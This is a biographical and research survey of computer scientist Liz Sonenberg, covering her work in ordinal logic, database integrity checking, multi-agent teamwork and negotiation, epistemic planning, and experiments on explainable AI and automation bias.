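# Liz Sonenberg: career and research in multi-agent systems

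## Who is Liz Sonenberg, and how did her career develop?

Liz (Elizabeth) Sonenberg is an Australian computer scientist and emeritus professor in the School of Computing and Information Systems at the University of Melbourne. She trained as a mathematical logician, moved into computing by the early 1980s, and from the 1990s worked mainly on artificial intelligence, particularly how programs can work in teams with each other or with people. She also held senior posts at Melbourne, including Dean of Science and several Pro Vice-Chancellorships, which are executive roles that each cover one area, such as research collaboration. Since 2023 she has chaired the group that advises the Australian government on national research infrastructure.

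Several terms recur in accounts of her work. An *agent* is a program or robot that senses its situation, chooses actions and pursues goals with some independence, such as a program that bids in an online auction on its owner's behalf. A *multi-agent system* consists of several agents that act in a shared setting and must cooperate, compete or negotiate. A *BDI agent* is designed around beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). Committing to a plan lets the agent act without weighing every option again at each step. In a *human-agent team*, people and agents depend on each other to carry out a task. *Explainable AI* covers methods that give people reasons for an AI system's outputs or actions, such as why a program turned down a loan application.

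### Logic at Monash

Sonenberg took her bachelor's degree and PhD at Monash University and a graduate diploma at the University of Melbourne, according to her University of Melbourne staff profile, *Prof Liz Sonenberg*. She wrote her doctoral thesis under the name Elizabeth Alice Wachs. Her first paper, *On the elementary theory of inductive order* (Sonenberg, 1978), connects the two names because it describes the work as part of the author's PhD thesis and lists that thesis under "Wachs, E.A." J. N. Crossley supervised the thesis, and Monash approved the degree in October 1976.

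The thesis is about ordinals, the numbers that mark positions in a line even when the line is infinite. After the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on come ω, ω+1, ω+2 and, further along, ω+ω, ω² and ω^ω. The ordinals are *well-ordered*, which means that every non-empty collection of them has a least member, so you cannot count down through them for ever. First-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, cannot express this property because its quantifiers ("for all", "there is") range over single elements, not arbitrary collections. As a result, an ordering that is not well-ordered can satisfy all the same first-order sentences as an ordinal. For example, the natural numbers followed by a copy of the integers contain an endless descent, but this ordering satisfies the same first-order sentences about "less than" as the natural numbers alone. Logicians call it a non-standard model.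 In the published abstract of her thesis, *Models of well-orderings*, Wachs (1977) set out to describe the non-standard models of the ordinals, both with the ordering alone and with addition and multiplication.

Her main tool was a comparison test that Roland Fraïssé and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht had introduced independently. It is easiest to picture as a game. In each round, an attacker picks an element from either of two orderings, and a defender answers with an element from the other, trying to keep the chosen elements in matching order. If the defender can survive any number of rounds agreed in advance, the two orderings satisfy the same first-order sentences. For example, the sentence "there is a last element" is true in ω+1 but false in ω, so the attacker can win in two rounds. The attacker picks the last element of ω+1, the defender answers with some number *n* in ω, and the attacker picks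 *n*+1. The defender then has no larger element to play in ω+1.

For ordinals, the game has an arithmetical equivalent, and Wachs called most of the thesis a study of that equivalent. Two ordinals are congruent modulo ω^n if they leave the same remainder on division by ω^n and either both or neither are smaller than ω^n. They satisfy the same first-order sentences about order exactly when they are congruent modulo ω^n for every finite *n*. So ω^ω and ω^ω·2 satisfy the same sentences, since each ω^n divides both without remainder, while ω and ω+1 do not, since division by ω leaves remainders of 0 and 1.

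She extended the congruence to a wider class of orderings, including some that are not well-ordered. She needed two versions of it because two orderings in this class can agree on every first-order sentence and still differ in a stronger language that adds quantifiers over finite sets. She used this to describe every model of the theory consisting of the sentences true in all ordinals, and she extended Ehrenfeucht's results on ordinal arithmetic to non-standard models. Her method relied on an approximation to the Cantor normal form, which expresses an ordinal as a sum of powers of ω, and she judged that her results reached the limit of what such an approximation could achieve. A second paper, *Non-Standard Models of Ordinal Arithmetics*, followed in 1979.

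### From programs to databases

Her next listed publication is already in computer science. She co-wrote *Fixed point theorems and semantics: A Folk Tale* (1982), which appeared in *Information Processing Letters*. Semantics here means the mathematical meaning of a program. According to the textbook chapter *Domain Theory and Fixed-Point Semantics*, one branch, denotational semantics, aims to describe programming languages mathematically and independently of how they operate when run. Recursion makes this awkward because a recursive definition uses the function it is meant to define. For example, a programmer can define the factorial function by saying that *f*(0) = 1 and that *f*(*n*) = *n* · *f*(*n*−1) for larger *n*.

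Fixed points remove the circularity. The definition can be read as an operation τ that takes any partly defined function *g* and returns a new function, with value 1 at 0 and *n* · *g*(*n*−1) elsewhere. Applying τ to the function that has no values gives a function with a value only at 0, and each further application adds a value at the next number. The limit of this sequence is the factorial function *f*. Applying τ to *f* changes nothing (τ(*f*) = *f*), which is what "fixed point" means, and the theorems give the conditions under which an operation has one. This was a small change for someone trained in model theory, since the question is still which mathematical object satisfies a given set of formal conditions.

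The same construction gives a meaning to a deductive database, which stores facts together with rules for deriving more facts. The system applies the rules to the stored facts, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. Negation can keep this procedure from ever finishing, as with the rule "*p* holds if *p* does not hold". *Stratified* databases avoid this by forbidding recursion through negation. Their relations fall into layers, and the system finishes each layer before a higher one relies on a fact being absent from it.

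In *Integrity Constraint Checking in Stratified Databases*, Lloyd, Sonenberg and Topor (1987) addressed the practical problem of enforcing integrity constraints, which are conditions that a database must satisfy at all times. The obvious method, testing every constraint against the whole database after every update, takes too long for large databases.

Decker and Martinenghi (2024), in *Don't go gaga with GIGO*, give an example that shows why most of that work is unnecessary. A conference keeps records of who submitted which paper, who reviews which paper, and who has published with whom. Its policy is that nobody may review their own paper or a paper by a past or present co-author. Written as a condition that must never come true, the co-author part of the policy reads:

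> *R* reviews *S*, and *A* is an author of *S*, and some publication *P* has both *R* and *A* as authors.

Suppose an organiser adds a new paper by Ann and assigns Bob to review it. A full check would go through every reviewer, submission and joint publication on file. But the policy held before the update, so any breach must involve one of the two new facts. The system can therefore replace the variables with the new names, which reduces the long condition to "some publication has both Bob and Ann as authors". A few similar checks cover the remaining possibilities, such as Bob being an author of the new paper, or another of its reviewers having published with Ann. The system doesn't need to look at review assignments for other papers, even if there are 3,000 of them.

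*Integrity Checking in Deductive Databases*, a 1987 paper by Kowalski, Sadri and Soper, compares this approach with their own and describes it as having two stages. The system first derives from the update a simplified set of constraints, usually fewer and more specific than the originals, and then evaluates them. Jean-Marie Nicolas had worked out the idea for ordinary relational databases in 1982. Lloyd, Topor and their co-workers, including Sonenberg, extended it to databases with rules, where an update can have indirect effects. In one of the paper's examples, a rule grants right of residence to registered aliens who have no criminal record, and a constraint requires every employed person to have right of residence. Alan is employed and a registered alien. When a clerk adds a criminal record for Alan, his right of residence is no longer derivable and the database breaks its constraint,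 even though nobody has deleted anything. A checker that looked only for constraints mentioning criminal records would miss this.

The method has lasted, and it requires less than its inventors supposed. Almost everyone who worked on simplified checking assumed that the database had to be free of violations before the update, but hardly any real database is. Decker and Martinenghi showed that the methods of Nicolas and of Lloyd, Sonenberg and Topor work without that assumption, provided that the implementation does not optimise across several constraints at once. If an author in the conference database already reviews their own paper, that violation remains, but passing the simplified check still guarantees that every case that was in order before the update is in order after it. Not every correct simplification has this property, and Decker and Martinenghi construct a small counterexample.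 They suggest the property would be useful when a company takes over a competitor and has to run the merged databases immediately, errors included.

Sonenberg's interests were already widening in 1988, when the bibliography page *Liz Sonenberg* lists a knowledge-based simulation of critical incidents in anaesthesia alongside two more database papers. *Planned Team Activity*, an early paper on teams of agents, followed in 1992. Agents dominate the list from the late 1990s, and papers on explainable AI appear from 2017. In *Professor Liz Sonenberg*, ACEMS, an Australian research centre for mathematics and statistics, describes her contribution as the design of reasoning mechanisms that are expressive enough for their task but tractable enough to run inside software. Her database work on simplified constraint checking had the same aim, since it allowed any first-order sentence as a constraint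 while limiting the computation needed to evaluate it.

### Posts at the University of Melbourne

Sonenberg's own list, *Recent Publications*, shows that she was issuing technical reports through the Department of Computer Science by the mid-1990s. The University of Melbourne's archive entry *Sonenberg, Elizabeth (Liz)* (2018) dates her promotion to professor to "2000?", and no firmer date is on record.

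She was a professor of information systems, the study of how organisations and people use computing, and she headed the Department of Information Systems. The department then belonged to the Faculty of Science, according to her author biography at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. That helps to explain how a computer scientist came to lead the faculty as Dean of Science. She was dean in 2008 or 2009, and perhaps in both years. Peter Rathjen was still dean when the faculty newsletter, University of Melbourne's *Science Matters* (2007), came out in September 2007, and she became a Pro Vice-Chancellor in 2010. A biographical note from a professional association for information management, IRMA's *Liz Sonenberg*, describes her as "currently Dean" and mentions a board term that ended in 2008, so it dates from that year or later.

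Her first Pro Vice-Chancellorship, for Research Collaborations, ran from 2010 to 2013. Outside Opinion, a consultancy where she is a senior associate, states in *Professor Liz Sonenberg* that her earlier duties at this level included helping researchers from different disciplines work together across the University. These duties fit the title of the 2010 to 2013 post.

Her later roles concerned the University's own information and computing. As Pro Vice-Chancellor (Digital and Data), she guided its digital and data strategy, governance and policies. The University of Melbourne archive again gives an uncertain starting date, "2016?", but she certainly held the post by late 2018, when the archivists wrote the entry. STEM Women's *Liz Sonenberg*, a profile in a directory of Australian women in science and technology, shows that she was also Pro Vice-Chancellor (Research Systems) at the same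 time. In that post she oversaw the business systems that support research. A university of Melbourne's size needs software to track grants, contracts, ethics approvals and publications, and these systems tend to develop separately.

Her last post, Pro Vice-Chancellor (Systems Innovation), continued that work. The job was to promote a coherent approach to research systems across the University, according to the University of Melbourne's *Professor Liz Sonenberg*. She also contributed to the University's planning and investment in technology generally, according to Outside Opinion.

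She kept her chair and continued to publish throughout, though the chair moved from Science to Engineering. In an undated profile from her years in the Digital and Data post, ACEMS credits her with 21 PhD graduates and more than $2.5 million in competitive national grants. The bibliography page lists at least 126 papers from 1978 to 2025, and the University of Melbourne profile, which has broader coverage, lists 162 scholarly works. Much of the research on explanation dates from the years when she was also running university systems.

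### Retirement and honours

Sonenberg retired from full-time work in 2026 and is now an emeritus professor. She appears to be continuing some research, as the University of Melbourne still lists a grant project from 2026 under her name, *An Interventionist Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

In 2020, late in her career, Sonenberg received her main research honour, the award for Distinguished Research Contribution at the Australasian AI Awards. The University's profile links the awards to the national AI committee of the Australian Computer Society.

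Sonenberg also marks three best-paper awards in her publication list. *Plans as Products of Learning*, written with Samin Karim and Budhitama Subagdja, won at a 2006 conference on intelligent agent technology in Hong Kong. *An Empirical Study of Interest-based Negotiation*, written with Philippe Pasquier and three others, won at an international conference on electronic commerce in 2007. It deals with agents that bargain by discussing the goals behind their demands. *Mobile Solutions for Front-Line Health Workers in Developing Countries*, written with six colleagues, won at a 2009 conference on e-health and had little to do with agent theory.

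## What did she contribute to research on teamwork and negotiation?

Most of Sonenberg's work on agents concerns what they need to know about each other to act together. In the 1990s she and her colleagues wrote plans for whole teams of agents. They later studied how agents with different goals negotiate, how agents take account of each other's beliefs when planning, and which messages help a team succeed.

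### Team plans

A BDI agent usually has a library of ready-made plans for responding to events. Sonenberg, David Kinny, Magnus Ljungberg, Anand Rao, Gil Tidhar and Eric Werner extended this design to teams in *Planned Team Activity*, presented in 1992 and published in 1994. They set out a language for writing joint plans, a way for agents to form a team with the right skills, and a way for team members to coordinate their actions as they carry out a plan.

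In an invented example, a flood has cut off a house, and a drone, two trucks and a boat are available to take medicine to it. All four have the same joint plan, in which a scout checks the bridge and then a carrier takes the medicine across.

1. **Finding a capable team.** A team's library contains only the plans that all its members hold, so every member already knows the procedure. Each agent or group also has a fixed set of skills, which are the basic actions it can perform. The agents can therefore work out before any emergency which groups could carry out the plan, and this speeds up the search for a team when the flood comes.
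2. **Assigning roles.** Team formation is under central control. The organiser makes the drone the scout and the first truck the carrier, which turns the general plan into a "role plan" that names who does what.
3. **Committing to the plan.** The members adopt a joint intention, which includes a duty to communicate. The role plan therefore has an extra message after each step, in which the agent responsible tells the others whether it succeeded or failed. The truck sets off only after the drone reports that the bridge is safe.
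4. **Handling failure.** If the first truck breaks down, it reports this and the team backtracks. The team can give the carrier's role to the second truck or choose a different action, such as sending the boat. If it has no alternative, the plan fails.

Choosing the team can still take too long if the agents must first exchange details of their abilities and workloads. Tidhar, Rao and Sonenberg addressed this in *Guided Team Selection* (1996) by letting the system's developer write recipes, called allocations, for choosing a team. An allocation lists the abilities the team needs and any conditions to check when choosing it. For the flood, it might require one agent that can survey a bridge and one truck with at least half a tank of fuel. This saves time in an emergency, but the developer has to foresee what kind of team each situation will need.

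Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus (1996), two computer scientists who had developed a rival theory of collaboration called SharedPlans, acknowledged that the 1992 scheme had a more detailed semantics than their own theory and gave agents a general way to synchronise their actions, which theirs did not. They objected mainly that it could not handle partial plans. In their running example, Kate and Dan agree to cook dinner, with Kate making the appetiser, Dan making lasagne, and both making the dessert. People can commit to a plan like this before they have chosen a dessert, but the agents in *Planned Team Activity* needed a complete plan from the library. The agents also could not combine parts of different members' plans or bring in an outside agent for one step.

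Another objection was that the 1992 scheme treated skills as fixed, so a truck with an empty tank would still count as able to drive. The run-time conditions in *Guided Team Selection* partly answer this, since a developer can include a fuel check. Grosz and Kraus also found no account of helpful behaviour in the scheme. If a fallen tree blocked the truck's road, the drone would not look for another route unless the plan already told it to.

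A military simulation soon showed how much a team's handling of failure matters. In *Teamwork in Real-world, Dynamic Environments*, Tambe (1996) described a company of up to eight simulated attack helicopters, each flown by a pilot agent with about 1,000 rules. The agents had individual instructions for coordinating with one another but no explicit team plan. During a three-day exercise in October 1995, the scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for it to report that the battle position was clear. On another occasion, the commander flew home after the mission and left other helicopters behind because the partner that should have kept it in touch with them had been shot down.

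Tambe concluded that agents need explicit team plans and a model of team members' obligations to each other, and cited the 1992 work as one of the theories that had begun to provide such models. But the new system instead used the joint intentions framework of Philip Cohen, Hector Levesque and colleagues, so its success would support the general idea of team plans more than Sonenberg's version of it.

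The helicopter case also shows a problem with any scheme that relies on agents to report their own failures, because a crashed scout cannot send a message. Tambe therefore had team members keep track of one another. If the lost agent was the only one that could do something essential, the others would conclude that the joint plan had failed. Otherwise they would carry on, as a company of eight helicopters should when it loses one. Tambe also dropped the rule that agents must always report, since a radio message can give away a helicopter's position. An agent would send a message only if the benefit to the team outweighed the drawbacks.

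Sonenberg later studied teams whose structure changes during a task. She worked on the reorganisation of agent societies with Virginia and Frank Dignum, and on improvised coordination with Kathleen Keogh and Wally Smith. One of her papers with Keogh and Smith, *Coordination in Adaptive Organisations* (2009), extends SharedPlans, the theory that Grosz and Kraus had earlier contrasted with her own.

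### Negotiating over goals

Unlike members of a team, agents that trade with each other usually don't share a goal. In the simplest form of automated bargaining, they exchange offers until they agree or give up. From 2003, Sonenberg, Iyad Rahwan and Frank Dignum, later joined by Philippe Pasquier, developed an alternative called interest-based negotiation, in which agents can also explain the goals behind their demands. This is one form of argumentation-based negotiation, where agents give reasons as well as offers. Sonenberg and Rahwan surveyed that wider field in 2003 with Nicholas Jennings and three others.

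Suppose, in another invented example, that a buyer will pay at most $200 to hire a car and the seller needs at least $250. No price suits both, so bargaining over the car fails. The buyer then reveals that it wants the car only to get to Sydney, and that getting there is worth $200. The seller can also supply a train ticket, at a cost of $150, and offers it for $180. The buyer gains $20 and the seller gains $30.

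The ticket was available from the start, but the agents could not discover it by exchanging offers about car hire. In general, two agents can make a worthwhile deal if the seller can provide something that is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller. The car would cost the seller $50 more than it is worth to the buyer, whereas the ticket would cost $50 less than its worth to the buyer. Talking about goals helps because it lets the agents compare several ways of meeting the same need.

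Revealing a goal doesn't always help. If the ticket cost the seller $210, there would still be no deal. If the car cost the seller only $120, the agents could agree on the car and share a gain of $80, so switching to the ticket would leave them worse off overall. Revealing a goal can also weaken a bargaining position. Once the seller knows that reaching Sydney is worth $200 to the buyer, it can ask $199 for the ticket and keep almost all of the gain. The buyer would do better to name the destination without revealing how much it would pay to get there.

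Supporters of argumentation-based negotiation had often assumed, with little evidence, that it led to better deals. Pasquier, Sonenberg and their colleagues tested this assumption in *An Empirical Study of Interest-based Negotiation* (2007), which they expanded for a journal in 2011. In their computer simulations, pairs of agents bargained by "monotonic concession", in which an agent can repeat its last offer or make a better one but cannot take back a concession. The agents did better when they could also exchange information about their goals and other ways of achieving them. Such a simulation can show that better deals exist and that agents can find them, but it is weaker evidence about a marketplace where agents have reasons to lie about what they want.

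The group also formally analyzed which deals each method can reach (2009). Rahwan and Sonenberg worked with Peter McBurney and Jennings to develop STRATUM, a methodology for designing negotiation strategies (2007). Sonenberg also lists work on using negotiating programs on mobile devices to help people coordinate at short notice.

### Planning with beliefs about beliefs

Agents that negotiate or work in a team often need *nested beliefs*, which are beliefs about another's beliefs, such as "Ann believes that Bob believes the door is locked". Sonenberg was working on these by 1997, when she and Graham Barrington wrote the workshop paper *Following the path to the gorillas ... or the banana tree*. Her best-known work on nested beliefs came almost two decades later, in automated planning.

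A classical planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. It treats the situation as a list of facts, and each action makes some facts true and others false. *Epistemic planning* adds what agents know or believe, so a goal can be "Bob believes the door is locked" and telling Bob something can be a step in the plan. According to *Fast and Slow Planning* (2023), the structures needed to represent several agents' knowledge take so much computation that planning is often infeasible.

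*Planning Over Multi-Agent Epistemic States* (2015) avoided most of this difficulty by turning beliefs into ordinary facts. Sonenberg wrote it with Christian Muise, Vaishak Belle, Paolo Felli, Sheila McIlraith, Tim Miller and Adrian Pearce. Their method plans from the viewpoint of one agent and limits how deeply beliefs can nest. Within that limit, each statement such as "Bob believes the door is locked" becomes a single item that is true or false, just like "the door is locked", so a classical planner can process it without treating beliefs differently from other facts.

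Plans must still follow the logic of belief, so the translation adds effects to each action. Suppose Ann wants the door locked and wants Bob to believe that it is. One effect added to "lock the door" is that Bob comes to believe the door is locked if he is in the room. Another removes any belief of his that it is unlocked, since he cannot consistently believe both. The planner finds a one-step plan if Bob is in the room, but has to add another step, such as phoning him, if he is elsewhere.

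The price is a longer list of facts. Take one physical fact, such as whether the door is locked. There are two basic statements about it, "locked" and "not locked", and the planning agent may be unsure of both. Each layer of belief adds a choice of agent and a choice between "believes" and "does not believe". With *n* agents, every new layer therefore has 2*n* times as many statements as the one before. Up to depth *d*, the total is

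> 2 × (1 + 2*n* + (2*n*)² + … + (2*n*)^*d*).

| Agents | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 42 | 170 |
| 3 | 14 | 86 | 518 |
| 5 | 22 | 222 | 2,222 |

These totals are for a single physical fact. A problem with 20 such facts, five agents and three layers would have 44,440 statements. Some are redundant, such as "Ann believes that Ann believes the door is locked", but the number grows so quickly that the method needs a limit on depth. Many everyday tasks need only one or two layers.

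The method also can't represent disjunctive beliefs, which contain an "or". It can represent Bob's belief that the key is in the drawer, but not his belief that the key is in the drawer or the car when he doesn't know which. This rules out representing that someone knows *whether* something is true, which is a common and useful kind of knowledge. If Ann sees Bob check the lock, she learns that he knows whether the door is locked, so she can ask him even if she doesn't know what he found. But what she learns is a disjunction, "Bob knows it is locked or Bob knows it is not locked". In a 2016 paper, *'Knowing Whether' in Proper Epistemic Knowledge Bases*, Miller, Felli, Muise, Pearce and Sonenberg added this case back without allowing disjunctions in general.

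At about the same time, Filippos Kominis and Hector Geffner also translated problems about several agents' beliefs into classical planning, with broadly similar results, according to *What you get is what you see* (2019). It credits the method of Muise, Sonenberg and their co-authors with handling nested beliefs, agents that differ from one another, and observations agents make when they are in the same place. The method also lets one agent reason as if it were another. The group issued an amended version of their paper in 2015, which *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) cites. In 2022, the same seven researchers published a fuller account in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, which keeps the single agent's viewpoint and the translation into classical planning.

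This work also gave Sonenberg a new way to approach team formation. In *Towards Team Formation via Automated Planning* (2015), she, Muise, Frank Dignum and three others considered an agent trying to form a team, which must find possible members, get them to commit and agree on a plan with them, without knowing in advance how they will respond. The researchers expressed these stages as an epistemic planning problem and used a planner to produce a plan with branches for the different responses, whereas in the 1990s a developer would have written by hand the procedure for choosing a team.

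### What teams tell each other

Too much communication can also harm a team, because every message takes time to send and read. Sonenberg worked with Julie Shah's robotics group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study which messages are worth sending. In *Implicit Coordination Strategies for Effective Team Communication* (2016), Abhizna Butchibabu, Christopher Sparano-Huiban, Sonenberg and Shah studied human teams carrying out tasks of varying complexity. Implicit coordination here means giving teammates information before they ask for it. For example, a member of a search team might announce which room they will search next, so nobody else goes there.

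The researchers compared the messages of the best and worst teams. The best teams used more implicit coordination, and their members were more likely to share what they intended to do next than to just report where they were. The comparison doesn't show that the messages caused the better results, since members of a team already doing well may have more time to keep each other informed.

Simulated agents allow a more direct test because the experimenter decides what they share. In *Communication and Shared Mental Models for Teams Performing Interdependent Tasks* (2016), Ronal Singh, Sonenberg and Miller tested whether it helped agents more to share their intentions or what they had learned about the world, such as what was in a room. Sharing intentions helped more when the agents depended heavily on each other's actions, but facts about the world were more useful when they could work more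 independently.

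## What has her work shown about explanation and deception?

Since 2017, much of Sonenberg's research has concerned how AI systems should explain their outputs to users. She and her colleagues first argued that explanations should draw on psychology, then built and tested explanations of this kind. They found that explanations don't stop people from following bad advice, and later tried showing people evidence without recommending an answer. She has also done a smaller body of work on stage magic, studying how people come to hold false beliefs.

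### Who are explanations for?

In *Explainable AI* (2017), Miller, Howe and Sonenberg warned that most AI researchers were building explanations for themselves and not for the intended users. They took their subtitle, *Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*, from a book by Alan Cooper, who blamed badly designed software on programmers who made the design decisions and designed for people like themselves. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg thought explainable AI would often fail in the same way if the experts who best understood a model decided what counted as a good explanation of it.

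Their evidence was a quick survey of a reading list that researchers had compiled for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 listed papers that were about the topic, 11 cited no research on how people explain things, and only one based its algorithm on such research. Fourteen presented something that could be evaluated, but only four of those used data from studies of human behaviour.

The survey was small, and its authors called it merely illustrative and pointed out a weakness in the scoring. A 2016 method for explaining classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) scored zero for its use of social science, although its inventors had run several experiments to learn how people judge explanations. A low score therefore doesn't prove that researchers ignored users. The authors argued that many researchers cannot run such experiments and would do better to start from what social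 scientists already know. The problem has persisted. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), which cites their paper, reports a large experiment on how developers struggle to design meaningful explanations for end users.

The most important finding they wanted AI researchers to adopt is that people's why-questions are contrastive. Someone who asks "Why did this happen?" usually means "Why did this happen instead of that?" Suppose Mr Jones opens a window. "Because he was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected him to leave it shut, but it doesn't help someone who expected him to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action. An AI system therefore needs to identify the alternative the user has in mind, which can be difficult. It then has less to explain, because only the difference between the two cases matters.

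People also expect an explanation to select one or two causes. They explain each other's behaviour by referring to beliefs, desires and intentions. Miller and colleagues noted that these are close to the concepts behind BDI agents, which Sonenberg had worked on since the 1990s.

Another finding is that people disproportionately favour simple explanations, even over ones that are more likely to be true. The paper suggested that simpler explanations might help to establish trust, because people are more likely to understand and accept them. But this finding is harder to apply safely, because people may accept a simple explanation just as readily when the system is wrong.

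### A game-playing agent that answers "why not?"

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019), Sonenberg and her three co-authors put contrastive explanation into practice. Their agent played a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II and used reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error which actions bring rewards. An agent like this can play well without any model of how its actions affect the game, so the researchers drew a diagram of what causes what, and the system learned the size of each effect during training.

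If a user asks why the agent built a supply depot and not a barracks, the system compares the actual situation with one in which a barracks would have been the better choice. In the paper's example, the agent has one supply depot, and a barracks would be better if the agent had three. The system explains that the agent built a depot because having more depots would help it eventually destroy more enemy units and buildings.

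The researchers divided 120 people into four equal groups. Participants watched clips of the game, and three of the groups could ask for explanations. They then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know", so answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8 points out of 16. Those who had seen causal explanations averaged 10.9, those who had seen simpler explanations that named a relevant variable averaged 9.0, and those who had seen none averaged 8.5.

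The causal explanations did not significantly increase trust in the agent. The method also requires someone to draw the causal diagram in advance, which was manageable for a game with four actions and nine variables but would be harder in a more complicated setting.

### When the advice is wrong

The StarCraft participants only had to predict what an agent would do. People who use AI to make decisions also have to notice when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (2023), Vered, Livni and colleagues, including Sonenberg, Miller and Howe, tested whether explanations based on cognitive principles would reduce this bias. Participants played a new version of the game Coloured Trails or carried out a simulated radiology task.

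The explanations did not reduce errors from relying too much on the system, and sometimes increased them. But they helped people finish sooner and often make more accurate decisions, without changing how demanding people found the task.

Accuracy can improve while automation bias stays the same or gets worse. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right on 80. Without explanations, a user follows 60 of the 80 correct recommendations and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, and so decides 70 cases correctly. With explanations, the user follows 76 of the correct recommendations and 12 of the wrong ones, and so decides 84 correctly. The user is now more accurate overall but also more likely to repeat the system's mistakes. In medicine, this could do more harm than good if those mistakes are the dangerous cases.

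Other research mostly supports the finding. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, concluded that explanations are often not enough to reduce automation bias or improve accuracy. It found that overly technical or overly simple explanations can even strengthen misplaced trust.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes an exception, a study in which radiologists saw AI output that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. They followed it in 65 of 180 cases when they had only the AI's answer, but in 32 of 180 when a heatmap also showed which parts of the image had influenced that answer. The heatmap may have helped because it was easy to check. A radiologist can see at a glance that a heatmap highlights healthy tissue, whereas checking a long written explanation may take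 as much work as solving the problem alone.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Most decision aids recommend an answer and then justify it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller suggested that they should instead help people examine the answers they are already considering, by giving evidence for and against each one. Sonenberg, Le, Miller and Ronal Singh built and tested a system of this kind in *Towards the New XAI* (2024).

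The task was to judge whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. The system uses six features of the house, such as its age, location and quality of construction. For each feature, it calculates a "weight of evidence" for each price range:

> weight of evidence = log (probability of the feature if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the feature if it is false)

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose the house is more than 50 years old, and that houses of this age make up 60% of low-priced houses, 30% of medium-priced ones and 10% of high-priced ones. If there are equal numbers of houses in each range, the weights (using natural logarithms) are:

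| Hypothesis | Old houses in this range | Old houses in the other two | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low price | 60% | 20% | +1.10 |
| Medium price | 30% | 35% | −0.15 |
| High price | 10% | 45% | −1.50 |

The system repeats this for the other five features. A conventional decision aid would then show the user the most probable range and the evidence for it. The hypothesis-driven version shows the evidence for and against all three ranges without choosing one, and the user decides. Users can see when two answers are almost equally well supported, and they can discount evidence they consider irrelevant. A doctor examining a photograph of a mole, for example, could ignore a high weight that came from the patient's dense hair.

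In the main experiment, 302 people judged the same 12 houses. One group saw the model's recommendation with the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but was not told which answer it supported. The third group saw the evidence for every answer. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was right about six and wrong about six.

| | Recommendation with its evidence | Evidence for a hidden answer | Evidence for every answer |
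|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance (following the model when it was wrong) | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance (departing from the model when it was right) | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

People get better Brier scores when they are confident in their right answers and unsure of their wrong ones. The group that saw evidence for every answer scored best, by a small but statistically significant margin, and took no longer than the others.

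Over-reliance fell by about 20 percentage points in both groups that saw no recommendation, so the fall seems to come from withholding the recommendation and not from showing evidence for the alternatives. The extra evidence did reduce under-reliance. People who saw evidence for every answer departed from the model in 24% of the cases where it was right, compared with 41% for people who saw evidence only for a hidden answer.

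Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with giving a recommendation, showing all the evidence lowered people's accuracy by about 7 percentage points when the model was right and raised it by at most 21 points when the model was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a better model, recommendations would produce more correct answers whenever the model was wrong less than about a quarter of the time. The model in this experiment was wrong half the time, which favoured the new method. People might also rely on a model differently once they had learned how accurate it was. Miller acknowledged in the original proposal that recommendations may still be best for some uses, such as making decisions at scale.

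Another 95 people did the same task and explained their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence for every answer used it more often than the other groups, who relied more on the features of the house and their own knowledge. But evidence can also mislead people. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone who saw this evidence chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

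The participants were also members of the public who worked with a single set of housing data, and experts may use such a system differently. Sonenberg and her colleagues have since adapted the method to medical images. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that shows evidence for and against different diagnoses of skin cancer.

### Explanations that people can act on

Someone whose loan application has failed may care less about understanding the decision than about changing it. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024), Singh, Miller and colleagues, including Sonenberg, proposed a way to measure whether an explanation is actionable, meaning that people can use it to identify steps that would change the decision. A journal article with nearly the same title followed in 2025. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) notes growing evidence that some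 explanations don't help users such as doctors and teachers to act.

The tool is a questionnaire in which users rate seven statements. They cover whether the information is clear, gives the reasons for the decision, is relevant to the user's circumstances, is socially appropriate, helps correct misunderstandings, suggests at least one feasible action, and lets the user break an action into explicit steps.

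The researchers tested it with 165 online participants and three kinds of explanation. For a failed loan application, a *prototype* describes a typical applicant, a *counterfactual* describes a similar applicant who would have succeeded, and a *directive* recommends actions, such as paying off a particular debt. About half the participants compared explanations in pairs and chose the more actionable one. They ranked directives first, counterfactuals second and prototypes last, both for loans and a second task about employees who might resign.

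The other participants used the questionnaire. Their answers differed significantly between directives and prototypes on all seven statements for loans and five for employees, but between directives and counterfactuals on only two for loans and one for employees. The paired comparisons had found a difference between directives and counterfactuals in both tasks, so asking people which explanation was more actionable was a better way to tell those two apart. The questionnaire does show where an explanation falls short. For example, people found counterfactuals about as good as directives for identifying a feasible action, but worse for breaking it into steps.

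All of these ratings concern imaginary decisions. Nobody had to pay off a debt or persuade an employee to stay, so the study measured whether the advice looked usable, not whether people could carry it out.

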